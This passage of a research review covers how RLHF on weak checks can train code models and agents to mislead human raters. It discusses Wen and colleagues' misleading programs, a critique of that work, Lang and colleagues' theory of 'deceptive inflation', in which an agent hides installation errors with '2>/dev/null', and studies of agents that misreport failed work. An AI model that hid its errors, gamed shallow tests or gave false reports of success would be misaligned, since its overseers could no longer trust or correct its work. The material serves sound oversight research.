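The two-test rule involved running the code, so unlike a reward model, it could not count a program that failed an easy test as one that passed. In that respect it was a better check than much of RLHF uses, and training on preference labels might let even cruder mistakes through.

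But preference labels can also reward readable code, which the tests ignore, and this would discourage the tangled code seen in Wen's experiment. A rater can also run the same test on both programs in a pair and compare the outputs, whereas the students in that experiment judged each program alone.

The students could run code, so the result does not cover people who judge a program only by reading it. They could have exposed the faults but chose too few inputs, or inputs that were too simple, as did some of the OpenAI reviewers who missed bugs despite being able to run the programs. A wrong program is more likely to pass a few tests when fewer inputs trigger its fault, and training on easy tests favours programs whose faults those tests do not trigger.

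Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the raters' skill, that they asked only whether each program was right or wrong, and that ordinary software engineering may differ from short algorithmic problems. Professional testers with an hour per program might have found most of the faults. But these students had ten minutes, a bonus for being right and a trial that removed careless workers, whereas the users whose votes rank chatbots often spend about a minute and receive no training.

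### Missing text in the training data

The paper's strongest claim is that the problem arises in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference. They argue that the training was not ordinary. They had planned to build on Wen's work and first repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others.

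Chandna and colleagues traced this to the data. The passages in the task are about 5,000 tokens long, but the training code cut them to 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received no passage at all. The policy therefore usually had too little information to find the right answer, and the reward model had no text to check it against, so training could reward little besides a persuasive argument.

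Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. They started from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, which could not take in such long texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

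This reversal is strong evidence against treating the original question-answering result as typical of RLHF, but it doesn't show which change mattered. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the whole original pattern to the missing text. Since the decline disappeared even with the text missing, the new starting model or the new instructions must also have played a part.

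They did not repeat the human study either. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at the level of guessing no longer meets their definition of exploiting the reward, which requires accuracy to fall, but it could still become more convincing to people. This concern is much weaker with the full passages, because the model did answer more questions correctly.

#### What the limits could do to programs

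The programming half had similar but milder limits. The training code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which shortened about a third of them (the critique gives both 30% and 35%). It also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, although some human-written solutions in APPS are longer.

Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write dense code so that its answers would fit, and may have written more complicated programs to cover cases that the missing part of a description might have mentioned. They did not retrain the programming model to check, but they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on programming.

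Several things support their doubt. The limit on length is a poor explanation for why wrong programs passed the raters' tests, though it could well explain why the trained model used fewer helper functions, which take up tokens. A reward for passing easy tests leads directly to wrong programs that pass them. Wen and colleagues also do not report different limits for the control run trained on all the tests. If that run had the same limits, they were not enough by themselves to mislead raters, though they could have made the effect of a weak reward worse.

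The shortened descriptions would need a very large effect to account for the result. If they affected 35% of the problems and the rest showed no change, the false positive rate on the affected problems would have had to rise by

$$\frac{18.3}{0.35} \approx 52 \text{ points}$$

That is a rough bound, since training on incomplete problems could also change how the model writes programs for complete ones.

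In their critique, Chandna and colleagues ran the published starting model on the APPS test problems and found that 35% of its programs were correct, close to the original result. If training left that share almost unchanged, a person who rejected every program without looking would be wrong about 35% of the time. The students were wrong 45.7% of the time on the trained model's programs. Rejecting everything would be useless for training, but the comparison shows how little a developer could learn from the students' checks about this model's average correctness.

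#### Wen's reply

Another version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, because they wanted to study what happens when a model learns from flawed supervision. They describe the work as a model organism, a system built to show a problem under controlled conditions. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, because they did not prompt or train the model to deceive and did not reward deception. They argue that using a reward the model can exploit does not make the exploitation intentional, since human preference models can be exploited too.

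They also defend hiding the passage from the reward model, which was meant to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that although the leading companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, many others do not. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

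The reply is persuasive about intention but much less so about realism. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions that mostly lack the text needed to answer them. A hurried person can still look up a doubtful quotation, but the reward model had nothing to check it against. The published paper's abstract describes "a standard RLHF pipeline", and the paper does not mention the shortened texts, so readers had no way to know about them.

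The reply works better for programming. The paper discloses that the reward was passing two easy tests and describes the pilot that led to this choice. The experiment remains decent evidence that a model trained on shallow checks will write wrong programs that pass people's shallow checks. It provides little evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial assistant, where the reward, the model and the raters all differ.

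### Weak and thorough tests on the same exercises

No later study appears to have repeated the programming experiment with human raters. The nearest follow-up, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), compares weak and thorough tests as rewards. Zhang trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 short Python exercises. One copy was rewarded for passing the exercises' original tests, about three for each, and the other for passing about a hundred additional tests instead. Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds, and then with two other small models.

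The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward, as expected if its tests were easier to pass. The extra reward did not reflect greater ability. Zhang scored both copies on new exercises using the additional tests. The copy trained on thorough tests was ahead by 0.20 points, and the analysis found that a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. Both copies were slightly better at programming than the starting model.

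Zhang examined all 2,821 of the first model's programs that earned a reward on the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 60%. Many of the others failed because of problems with the additional tests, such as invalid inputs or a wrong expected answer. So the model was rewarded for some programs with real bugs, but a program that fails a larger set of tests isn't always faulty.

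The model did not seem to get better at exploiting the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed flat during training, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate tricks in the code. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. This fits the earlier example, in which training makes the passing programs a model already writes more common, without favouring wrong ones over correct ones. But in about 12% to 14% of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the additional ones, so only those programs earned a reward.

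Zhang's results suggest that "learn to mislead" overstates what weak tests do, at least for small models and short training. They do not contradict Wen's main finding about raters, because Zhang's exercises were easier, the weak reward used all of the original tests rather than only the two easiest, and no person judged the programs. A model can gain as much ability from weak tests as from thorough ones and still write wrong programs that are harder for people to catch.

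Wen and colleagues have published the trained programming model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so other researchers could give its programs to new raters with more time or better tests. To find out how much the 384-token limits mattered, researchers would have to repeat the training without them and then run another human study.

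## Raters who see only the output log

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that introduced the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp an object because it was between the object and the camera. With that method, people judge only about 0.1% of what the agent does and the reward model scores the rest, so one misleading camera angle can affect all of training. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the training method, by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth and tell a grasp from a near miss.

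Raters of AI agents that work on computers can see equally little. An agent may run dozens of commands to install software, while the rater sees only the log, the text those commands print. The students in Wen's experiment could see the whole program but had too little time to check it, whereas a rater who has only a log may be unable to find out what happened even with unlimited time.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. In its main example, an agent installs software and can hide its errors by adding "2>/dev/null" to a command, which discards the error messages. A failed installation can then leave the same log as no attempt at all.

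### From the log to the preference label

Let $s$ be the true state, meaning everything that happened during the task, and let $G(s)$ be its true value to the rater. The rater sees only the observation $O(s)$, here the log. From a log $o$ they form a belief $B(s'\mid o)$, the probability that $s'$ is what really happened. The believed value of a task is the average over these possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

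Two tasks that leave the same log have the same believed value, however differently they went. Lang and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with believed value in place of reward:

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \sigma\big(G_{\text{obs}}(s_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(s_2)\big)$$

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, a clean log makes the rater 90% sure of success, and a visible error makes them certain of failure. A clean log then has a believed value of 0.9 and a log with an error has 0, so the rater prefers the clean log with probability $\sigma(0.9)$, about 71%. A reward model fitted to many such labels will score the clean log 0.9 higher. With enough data, it learns the believed value of every log, up to an added constant that doesn't change which policy is best.

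Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training therefore maximises the policy's average believed value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, while the developers want to maximise its average true value, $J(\pi)$:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big], \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G(s)\big]$$

A policy that succeeds half the time and shows its errors has a true value of 0.5 and a believed value of $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. A policy that succeeds only 30% of the time but always leaves a clean log has a true value of 0.3 and a believed value of 0.9. Training favours the second policy, although it is worse, because its believed value is twice as high.

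### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how much the rater overestimates or underestimates the value of a task. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the believed value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. The averages of these errors over everything a policy does are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$.

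| | True value | Believed value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 50% of the time, shows errors | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Succeeds 30% of the time, log always clean | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The paper defines two failures, each relative to a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true value. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more than they do the reference and also believe its value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than they do the reference but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did. The supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

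Their theorem says that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, at least one of these failures must be present. It has several conditions:

- The same state always produces the same observation.
- Raters choose by the formula above, and there are enough labels to reveal their choice probabilities exactly.
- Training finds a policy with the highest possible believed value.
- That policy does not have the highest true value, and the truly best policy it is compared with does not have the highest believed value.

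The proof takes a few lines. For any single task, $E^+ - E^-$ equals the believed value minus the true value, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaged over a policy, this gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The policy that training selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the example, the right-hand side rises from −0.05 to 0.6. More overestimation accounts for 0.63 of that 0.65 increase, and less underestimation accounts for the other 0.02.

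The same result holds for DPO. But the theorem does little more than identify the kind of error that must be present when training picks the wrong policy. It doesn't estimate how often that happens or how much worse the chosen policy is.

The definition of overjustification is also broader than its name suggests. The policy with the clean log meets it too, since its underestimation fell from 0.05 to 0.03 and its true value also fell. That policy did nothing to justify its behavior to the rater, and its underestimation fell only because it had fewer successes to underrate.

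Deceptive inflation is the more useful idea for code, and it is connected to the false positive rate. If a correct program is worth 1 and raters either accept or reject each program, the average overestimation is the share of all programs that are both wrong and accepted. Training raised both this share and the approval rate for Wen's model, so the trained model meets the definition relative to the model before training. The definition requires only that training rewards false beliefs, not that the model intends to deceive.

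### Installing software for a suspicious rater

In the paper's main example, it helps up to a point if raters distrust silence in the log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. Lang and colleagues let the penalty for hiding a failure vary. Suppose it brings the total penalty for a hidden failure to 6.

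A successful installation always prints a message, so a log that says nothing about CUDA means either that the agent never tried or that it failed and hid the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. With an installation that succeeds half the time, the values are:

| | True value | Believed value at 50% suspicion | Believed value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
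| Skips CUDA | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors when the rater's suspicion is 50%, and the honest policy when it is 90%. The agent's penalty is 5 for a visible failure and 6 times the rater's suspicion for silence, so the switch happens at about 83%, where the two penalties are equal.

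But a suspicious rater also penalises an agent that logs no errors because it never tried the installation. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should skip it. The true value of skipping is 1, while trying and showing the errors is worth −2.5. A rater with 90% suspicion values the skip at −4.4, because the log looks as though the agent hid errors, so training selects the policy that tries the installation and shows the errors. This is overjustification in the ordinary sense, since the agent wastes effort to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

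Even if raters were less suspicious, training would never select a policy of skipping the installation when that is the sensible choice, as long as the installation had any chance of working. An agent that tries the installation and hides its errors leaves either the same log as skipping or a success message, so it always looks at least as good to raters.

In the paper's other example, by contrast, an installer for NumPy, a Python library, prints nothing when it succeeds unless the agent asks for a long report, which the rater would rather not read. Say that a success is worth 5, or 4 with the long report, a failure is worth −1, and the installation works half the time. The quiet installation is best, with a true value of 2. But if the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, the rater's beliefs give a value of 4.5 to an agent that does nothing, 1.75 to the quiet installation, and 1.5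 to the one with the report, so training selects the agent that does nothing. If the rater is less than 30% sure, training selects the installation with the report, so it never selects the quiet one, however sure the rater is.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. The CUDA agent switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and so did the NumPy agent in all but four of the settings they tried. These runs confirm the algebra, but they don't show how suspicious real raters are or what a language model would learn from them.

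### When the true reward can be recovered

Developers are partly at fault because they treat a label about a log as a label about what happened. If they knew what the rater believed had happened, they could try to work out what the rater was judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a robot hand. If developers know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the rater's approval to grasping and reward grasping from then on.

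In the example with clean logs, the labels show that a clean log is worth 0.9 more than an error. The developers know that the rater was 90% sure of success. If they also assume that hidden and visible failures are worth the same, success must be worth $0.9/0.9 = 1$ more than failure. With this reward, the policy that shows its errors scores higher, as it should.

Without the assumption about failures, the answer is no longer unique. Write $a$ for the value of success and $h$ for the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure at 0. The labels fix only the average that the rater had in mind:

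$$0.9\,a + 0.1\,h = 0.9$$

The true values, $a = 1$ and $h = 0$, satisfy this. So do $a = 0.9$ and $h = 0.9$, which make a hidden failure as good as a success. Under the second reward, the policy with clean logs has a value of 0.9 and the honest policy has a value of 0.45. More labels cannot show which reward is right, because a rater would make the same choices under either.

Lang and colleagues prove the general rule. Apart from a constant, two value functions produce the same labels exactly when their difference $G'$ averages to zero under the rater's belief for every log:

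$$\sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G'(s) = 0 \quad\text{for every } o$$

They call the set of such differences the ambiguity. A difference counts only if it comes from adding up rewards for the individual steps of a task, and this restriction can remove the ambiguity altogether.

It does so in the NumPy example. The rater's labels don't directly give the value of installing Python alone, because the same log could also mean that NumPy installed quietly. But the logs for doing nothing, for a NumPy failure without Python, and for Python followed by a NumPy failure are unambiguous, so the value of Python alone can be calculated from their values by addition and subtraction. Subtracting it from the value the rater assigns to the ambiguous log leaves the part due to NumPy. If that part is 4.5 and the rater was 90% sure that NumPy had installed, NumPy is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

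In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the labels still determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward that greatly favours success with the messages off fits the labels perfectly, and an agent trained on it would hide its errors.

In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the reward in that setting was still ambiguous.

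#### Knowing what the rater believed

All of this assumes that developers know the rater's beliefs, which they cannot infer from preference labels. A rater who is 45% sure of success and values it at 2 gives the same labels as one who is 90% sure and values it at 1. Public datasets don't help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these typically record the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater preferred. Developers would have to ask raters separately what they thought had happened, and the answers would vary between raters.

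Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs do limited harm if there is no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered value shrinks along with the error in the assumed beliefs, but it can be many times larger. If a rater is 90% sure that NumPy installed and the developers assume 85%, the developers will put the value of the installation at 5.3 instead of 5. If the rater is 10% sure and the developers assume 5%, they will put it at 10 instead of 5.

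The original model requires raters to hold a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer, which nobody does. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, the broader properties that a rater cares about. For example, if a rater always believes that neat code is correct and messy code is wrong, the labels show only how much the rater values neatness and correctness together. A single neat program with an obvious bug is enough to show how much the rater values neatness alone. In general, what raters value can be recovered if their beliefs across all the outputs they see are varied enough to reconstruct, by adding and subtracting, every combination of features that can really occur.

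This is encouraging for code because raters do notice some bugs in neat programs. Lang and Forré also show that developers need not know the exact features a rater uses, as long as the developers' own set of features can express them. They suggest taking such a set from the internals of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to agents' open-ended work.

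Another difficulty, perhaps the greatest for programs, is that knowing correctness is worth 1 doesn't tell anyone which programs are correct. In the 2024 paper's model, the training system has access to the full state, which is reasonable for an installation because a script can check whether the software is there. But if a program has a bug that nobody has found, the developers can recover the right reward and still be unable to apply it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the case in which the learning system has no access to the state either. It estimates the hidden state from the recorded sequence of events and bounds the resulting error in the reward, but the method needs a reasonably accurate model of how events unfold.

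### Raters who learn and raters who check

The rater in these examples never learns from experience, so a clean log makes them 90% sure of success even when the policy fails 70% of the time. A real rater might eventually notice. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knows exactly which policy they are judging makes no error on average. If told that the agent always shows its errors, such a rater would treat a clean log as certain success and correctly value the policy at 0.5. If told that the other agent's logs are always clean, they would learn nothing from the log and correctly value that policy at 0.3.

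Knowing only how often clean logs mean success is much less useful. Suppose training has already produced the policy that hides its failures, and raters have learned that 30% of clean logs come from successful runs. They correctly value this policy at 0.3. But a policy that went back to showing errors would score $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, because half its logs would contain an error and raters would value the clean ones at only 0.3. Training would therefore still favor hiding failures, even though the raters are well calibrated.

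No way of scoring these logs can rank the honest policy first. Add a third policy that always fails and always shows an error. The honest policy produces each kind of log half the time, so its score is halfway between the scores of the two kinds. If clean logs score higher, the policy that always produces them scores highest. If errors score higher, the policy that always fails scores highest. If both score the same, all three policies tie. Lang and colleagues give an example with the same structure to show that the problem does not depend on how raters choose. The solution is to change what raters see. In the CUDA example, raters' suspicion worked when the installation was worth trying, because a successful installation printed a message that a failed one did not.

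A rater who can run something changes the observation in just this way. Suppose the rater tests the result whenever the log is clean, and the test exposes a share $d$ of the hidden failures. The policy that hides its failures then keeps its clean record on a share $1 - 0.7d$ of tasks, while the honest policy has one on half of them. The honest policy comes out ahead if

$$1 - 0.7\,d < 0.5, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

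The rater's confidence in a clean record cancels out. A check that finds half the hidden failures makes the rater's estimate more accurate, but the worse policy still ranks higher. The threshold is specific to this example, and a weaker check would be enough if the policies differed less in how often they look successful. Once the check is part of training, the policy can improve its score by failing in ways the check misses, as in Wen's experiment with easy tests.

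The model also leaves out the reports that real agents routinely write about their own work, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer. An agent that can write "all tests pass" can report success without achieving it, so even the CUDA rater would have reason to worry.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when an agent's tools failed, for instance because a file would not download, the agent often still returned a fluent answer that looked finished. The paper offers two plausible explanations: training rewards answers that look complete more strongly than it rewards sticking to verifiable information, and agents treat a brief error message as something they can ignore. It does not test whether raters' limited view was the cause.

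Newer models differ widely in how often they deceive. *AgentDecept* (2026) gave agents tasks under pressure and had an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, decide whether they had deceived anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception, GPT-6 Astra had few cases, and Claude Opus 5 had none in the runs where the judge reached a clear verdict. For most models, falsification was the most common kind of deception. So current training does not inevitably produce agents that misreport their work, at least not at a rate this test could detect. The judge could have missed false reports that were convincing enough.

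### What raters believe about the agent's ability

Raters' beliefs about how capable the agent is can also affect their labels, even when they see everything the agent has done. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a model in which a preference depends on the rater's reward and on what they think the agent can do, and derives a bound on the error that mistaken beliefs can cause.

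This matters most when raters judge unfinished work. Suppose one agent has started rewriting a whole module, which is worth 1 if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't, and another has made a small repair worth 0.6. A rater who reads the code and the log correctly, but thinks the first agent finishes such rewrites 90% of the time, will value the rewrite at 0.9 and prefer it. If the agent finishes only 30% of them, the rewrite is worth 0.3, and training on that preference encourages the agent to start work it usually can't finish.

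When raters judge finished code, their belief about the agent's ability would act more like the 90% in the earlier example, giving them a reason to trust a clean log from an agent with a good reputation. But agents now work for hours at a time, and raters who judge them step by step have to guess how well the agent will build on each step. A company could give its raters the agent's recent success rate on similar tasks, which costs little. It would have to measure that rate by some check other than the raters' approval, and update it regularly because the agent's abilities change during training.

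## Judges who can run the program

Someone who judges a program by reading it has to work out what it will do. Running the program removes the need for this, and so avoids a mistake that language models once made often.

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected model-written programs that were wrong but passed a weak check, which for one set of exercises meant passing a tenth of the tests. They mixed these with an equal number of correct programs and asked models to judge each one from its code and the task description. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and most of their mistakes were accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time.

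The team then showed the models a program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output. When the program was wrong on that input, most models frequently predicted the output of a correct program. In the median example, a model would predict 2.5 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4] when the code returns 3. The model identifies the program's purpose and predicts the output as if the code were correct. GPT-4 made this mistake less often, and the models that Farrag tested in November 2026 accepted only 1% of buggy short programs, so the earlier error rates are out of date. But running the program still gives its real output, whatever the judge thinks the program is for.

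### Choosing what to run

A person who can run a program still has to pick an input that exposes the fault, and OpenAI's reviewers and Wen's students often failed to do so. Two small experiments tested ways to help.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), 17 people chose among programs suggested by a model. Eight used an editor that showed the values of variables beside each line of code, and nine ran programs in the ordinary way. One task was to find the most common two-letter sequence in a text, with ties settled alphabetically. Three of the nine accepted a program that ignored ties. One of them never ran it. The other two ran only one suggestion on the text provided and didn't notice that two sequences were equally common. One of those two had also relied on a comment in the code about settling ties alphabetically, which the lines below it did not do.

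Nobody in the other group accepted a wrong program, and five of the eight found the problem with ties by looking at the intermediate values. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206).

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) gave 15 people five programs for each task, only one of them correct. They could run all five, but on average they answered correctly 40% of the time. In another condition, a model proposed two tests and the person said whether a correct program should pass each one. The system then removed the programs whose behavior didn't match the person's answers, and accuracy rose to 84%. Three or four programs usually remained, so the shorter list alone would raise the accuracy of a random guess from 20% to 33% at most. When people had to supply the expected output themselves, accuracy was 64%, which was not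 reliably better than 40%.

The system picks tests that divide the candidate programs as evenly as possible. Its score for a test is

$$s = \frac{\min(n_{\text{pass}},\, n_{\text{fail}})}{\max(n_{\text{pass}},\, n_{\text{fail}})}$$

where $n_{\text{pass}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of candidates that pass and fail. Take the three versions of the function that removes repeats from a list. All of them return [1, 2, 3] for [1, 2, 2, 3], so that test scores 0. On [3, 1, 3, 2], versions B and C return the right answer and version A does not, so the test scores 1/2. A computer can find such inputs without knowing the right answer, and the person only has to judge the few that matter. The method has nothing to offer if every candidate has the same fault, because no test can then separate them.

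### Votes cast after watching both programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public voting site that runs the programs being compared. A user asks for a program, two anonymous models each write one, and the site runs both in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. It shows the results side by side only when both are ready, so that users don't favour a model just for being faster. Users can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one program, for a tie, or for "both bad".

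In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses, involving ten models current in early 2025. The team also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. After discarding conversations that had fewer than two requests or in which no code ran, Zhuo and colleagues had 4,731 votes. Web design accounted for 36% of the requests, problem solving for 23% and games for 16%.

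The models' rankings depended somewhat on the kind of program. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini won most often overall and did especially well in Python, Java and C++, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong in creative coding. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did reasonably well in some web frameworks but poorly in games and diagrams. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model needed only three conversations in a category to be included.

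Two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the programs from 470 of the conversations again and voted without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. So the votes are fairly consistent, but this doesn't show how much running the programs helped, because nobody judged the same pairs from the code alone.

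Zhuo and colleagues made that comparison for AI judges. Each judge saw the users' requests and the two final programs, and chose the first, the second or a tie. In one condition, it also received the text output, the error messages and a screenshot. The percentages below show how often four of the 15 judges matched the user's vote. Random guessing would match about 33% of the time.

| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
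|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the judges improved. The two that got worse were both InternVL3 models, which apparently could not use the extra material well.

In Zhuo and colleagues' results, accuracy averaged over the seven proprietary judges rose by 15 points for diagrams, 9 for problem solving, 8 for scientific computing, 6 for games, 5 for web design and 3 for creative coding. They write that the gains were largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving, which fits the figure for diagrams, but games gained less than problem solving.

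Part of the improvement comes from judging appearance rather than correctness. The users voted after seeing the pages, so a judge that sees screenshots can better predict which page they found attractive. The gain on problem solving is better evidence that seeing results helps a judge assess whether a program works, because those programs mostly produce text or numbers. The screenshots also show only how a program looks when it starts, so the judges could not tell a working button from a broken one, as users could by clicking it.

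### Hard problems and the wrong answers GPT-4 wrote

*BigCodeArena* cannot show whether execution helps a judge find the correct program, because users' votes don't establish which program is correct. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 310 competition problems from APPS in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Each pair of programs contained the solution supplied by APPS and a GPT-4 program that had failed the problem's tests.

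AI judges without tools chose the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. The team then built an agent that first decides whether a tool would help. For code, it passes each program to a separate system that writes tests, runs them and reports a conclusion. A language model then makes the final choice. The agent was right in about 71% of pairs, even when the language model was the older GPT-3.5, which scored 31% without tools.

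A score below 50% means that something led the judges to prefer the wrong programs. In this dataset, GPT-4 wrote every wrong program and none of the correct ones, so a judge that favored GPT-4's style would score badly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models prefer text like their own. The judges may also have preferred tidy code, since contest solutions written by people are often terse. Gu and colleagues had found no sign that models judged their own programs less accurately than other models' programs, but their models judged one program at a time, so style had less chance to affect the result.

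A simple model shows why the low scores say little about the judges' skill. Suppose a judge can tell which program is correct in a share $k$ of pairs, and otherwise picks GPT-4's program with probability $b$. Its accuracy on this dataset is

$$k + (1-k)(1-b)$$

One of the judges scored 38%. A judge that can never tell which program is correct would get this score by picking GPT-4's program 62% of the time. So would a judge that can tell in 20% of pairs and picks GPT-4's program in 78% of the others. A second dataset with the authors reversed, so that GPT-4 wrote the correct programs and people wrote the wrong ones, would distinguish these cases. If a judge can tell in a fraction $k$ of pairs and picks GPT-4's program in a fraction $b$ of the others, its accuracy on the second dataset would be $k + (1-k)b$. Its average accuracy over the two datasets would be $(1+k)/2$, which doesn't depend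 on its preference for GPT-4's style.

That judge's accuracy rose to 72% with the tools. If it had known nothing before and its preferences did not change, running the code settled about 55% of the pairs. The 34-point gain therefore measures both how much execution adds to a judge's knowledge and how well it overrides a misleading preference. The gain would probably be smaller with a less lopsided dataset.

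The agent was still wrong in more than a quarter of the pairs, because it had to invent its own tests for hard problems. On easy exercises, judges without tools already scored above 97%, and the agent scored up to 9 points lower. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the execution system added noise. They describe such tools as a trade-off against complexity and cost, and recommend also trying simpler changes, such as a better prompt.

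### A test helps only if it runs

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoSQA+*, compared how well people and agents judge whether a Python function from public code does what a search engine user asked for. Three developers with three to five years' experience wrote and ran test programs for 1,000 pairs of queries and functions, then agreed on the correct labels. People who judged the pairs without test programs matched these labels 89.1% of the time. The language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% by reading, and an agent built on the same model scored 93.9%.

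The agent labels obvious cases immediately and tests only the unclear ones, about a third of the total. One query was how to check whether a folder exists and create it if not. The function being judged looked suitable, but when the agent tested it with "test_folder/sub_folder", it created only "test_folder". Its author presumably wrote it for paths that end in a file name, where leaving out the last part is correct. A reader could easily miss this, because the code does check for folders and create them.

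To find out which parts of the agent mattered, Gong and colleagues removed some of them:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model reads the code | 88.3% |
| Agent writes tests but does not run them | 85.2% |
| Agent predicts the results of its tests | 85.3% |
| Agent runs its tests as written | 85.4% |
| Agent also repairs tests that fail to start | 93.9% |

Running the tests as written worked less well than reading the code. Many tests stopped before they reached the function, often because a library was missing, and the agent then had to interpret an error message unrelated to the question. The repair step, which installs what is missing and tries again, added 8.5 points overall. If a third of these pairs also went to testing, the gain on the tested pairs was about 26 points. Predicting the test results did not work as well as running the tests, as the mistakes in Gu's experiment would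 suggest.

The comparison favours the agent a little, because the ground truth also came from running tests. A query such as "python fabric verbose logging" can mean several things, and whoever writes a test program has to choose one of them. But some errors in the human labels counted against the agent. Gong and colleagues examined a small sample of its supposed mistakes and blamed the human label for 30% of them.

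Tests also made people more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, developers who wrote tests scored 0.82, and people who judged without tests scored 0.60. Judging a pair took 34 minutes with tests and 8 minutes without. At 34 minutes each, checking all 412,080 pairs in the dataset would take about 234,000 hours of expert work, whereas the agent labelled them for $257.

### What a run leaves hidden

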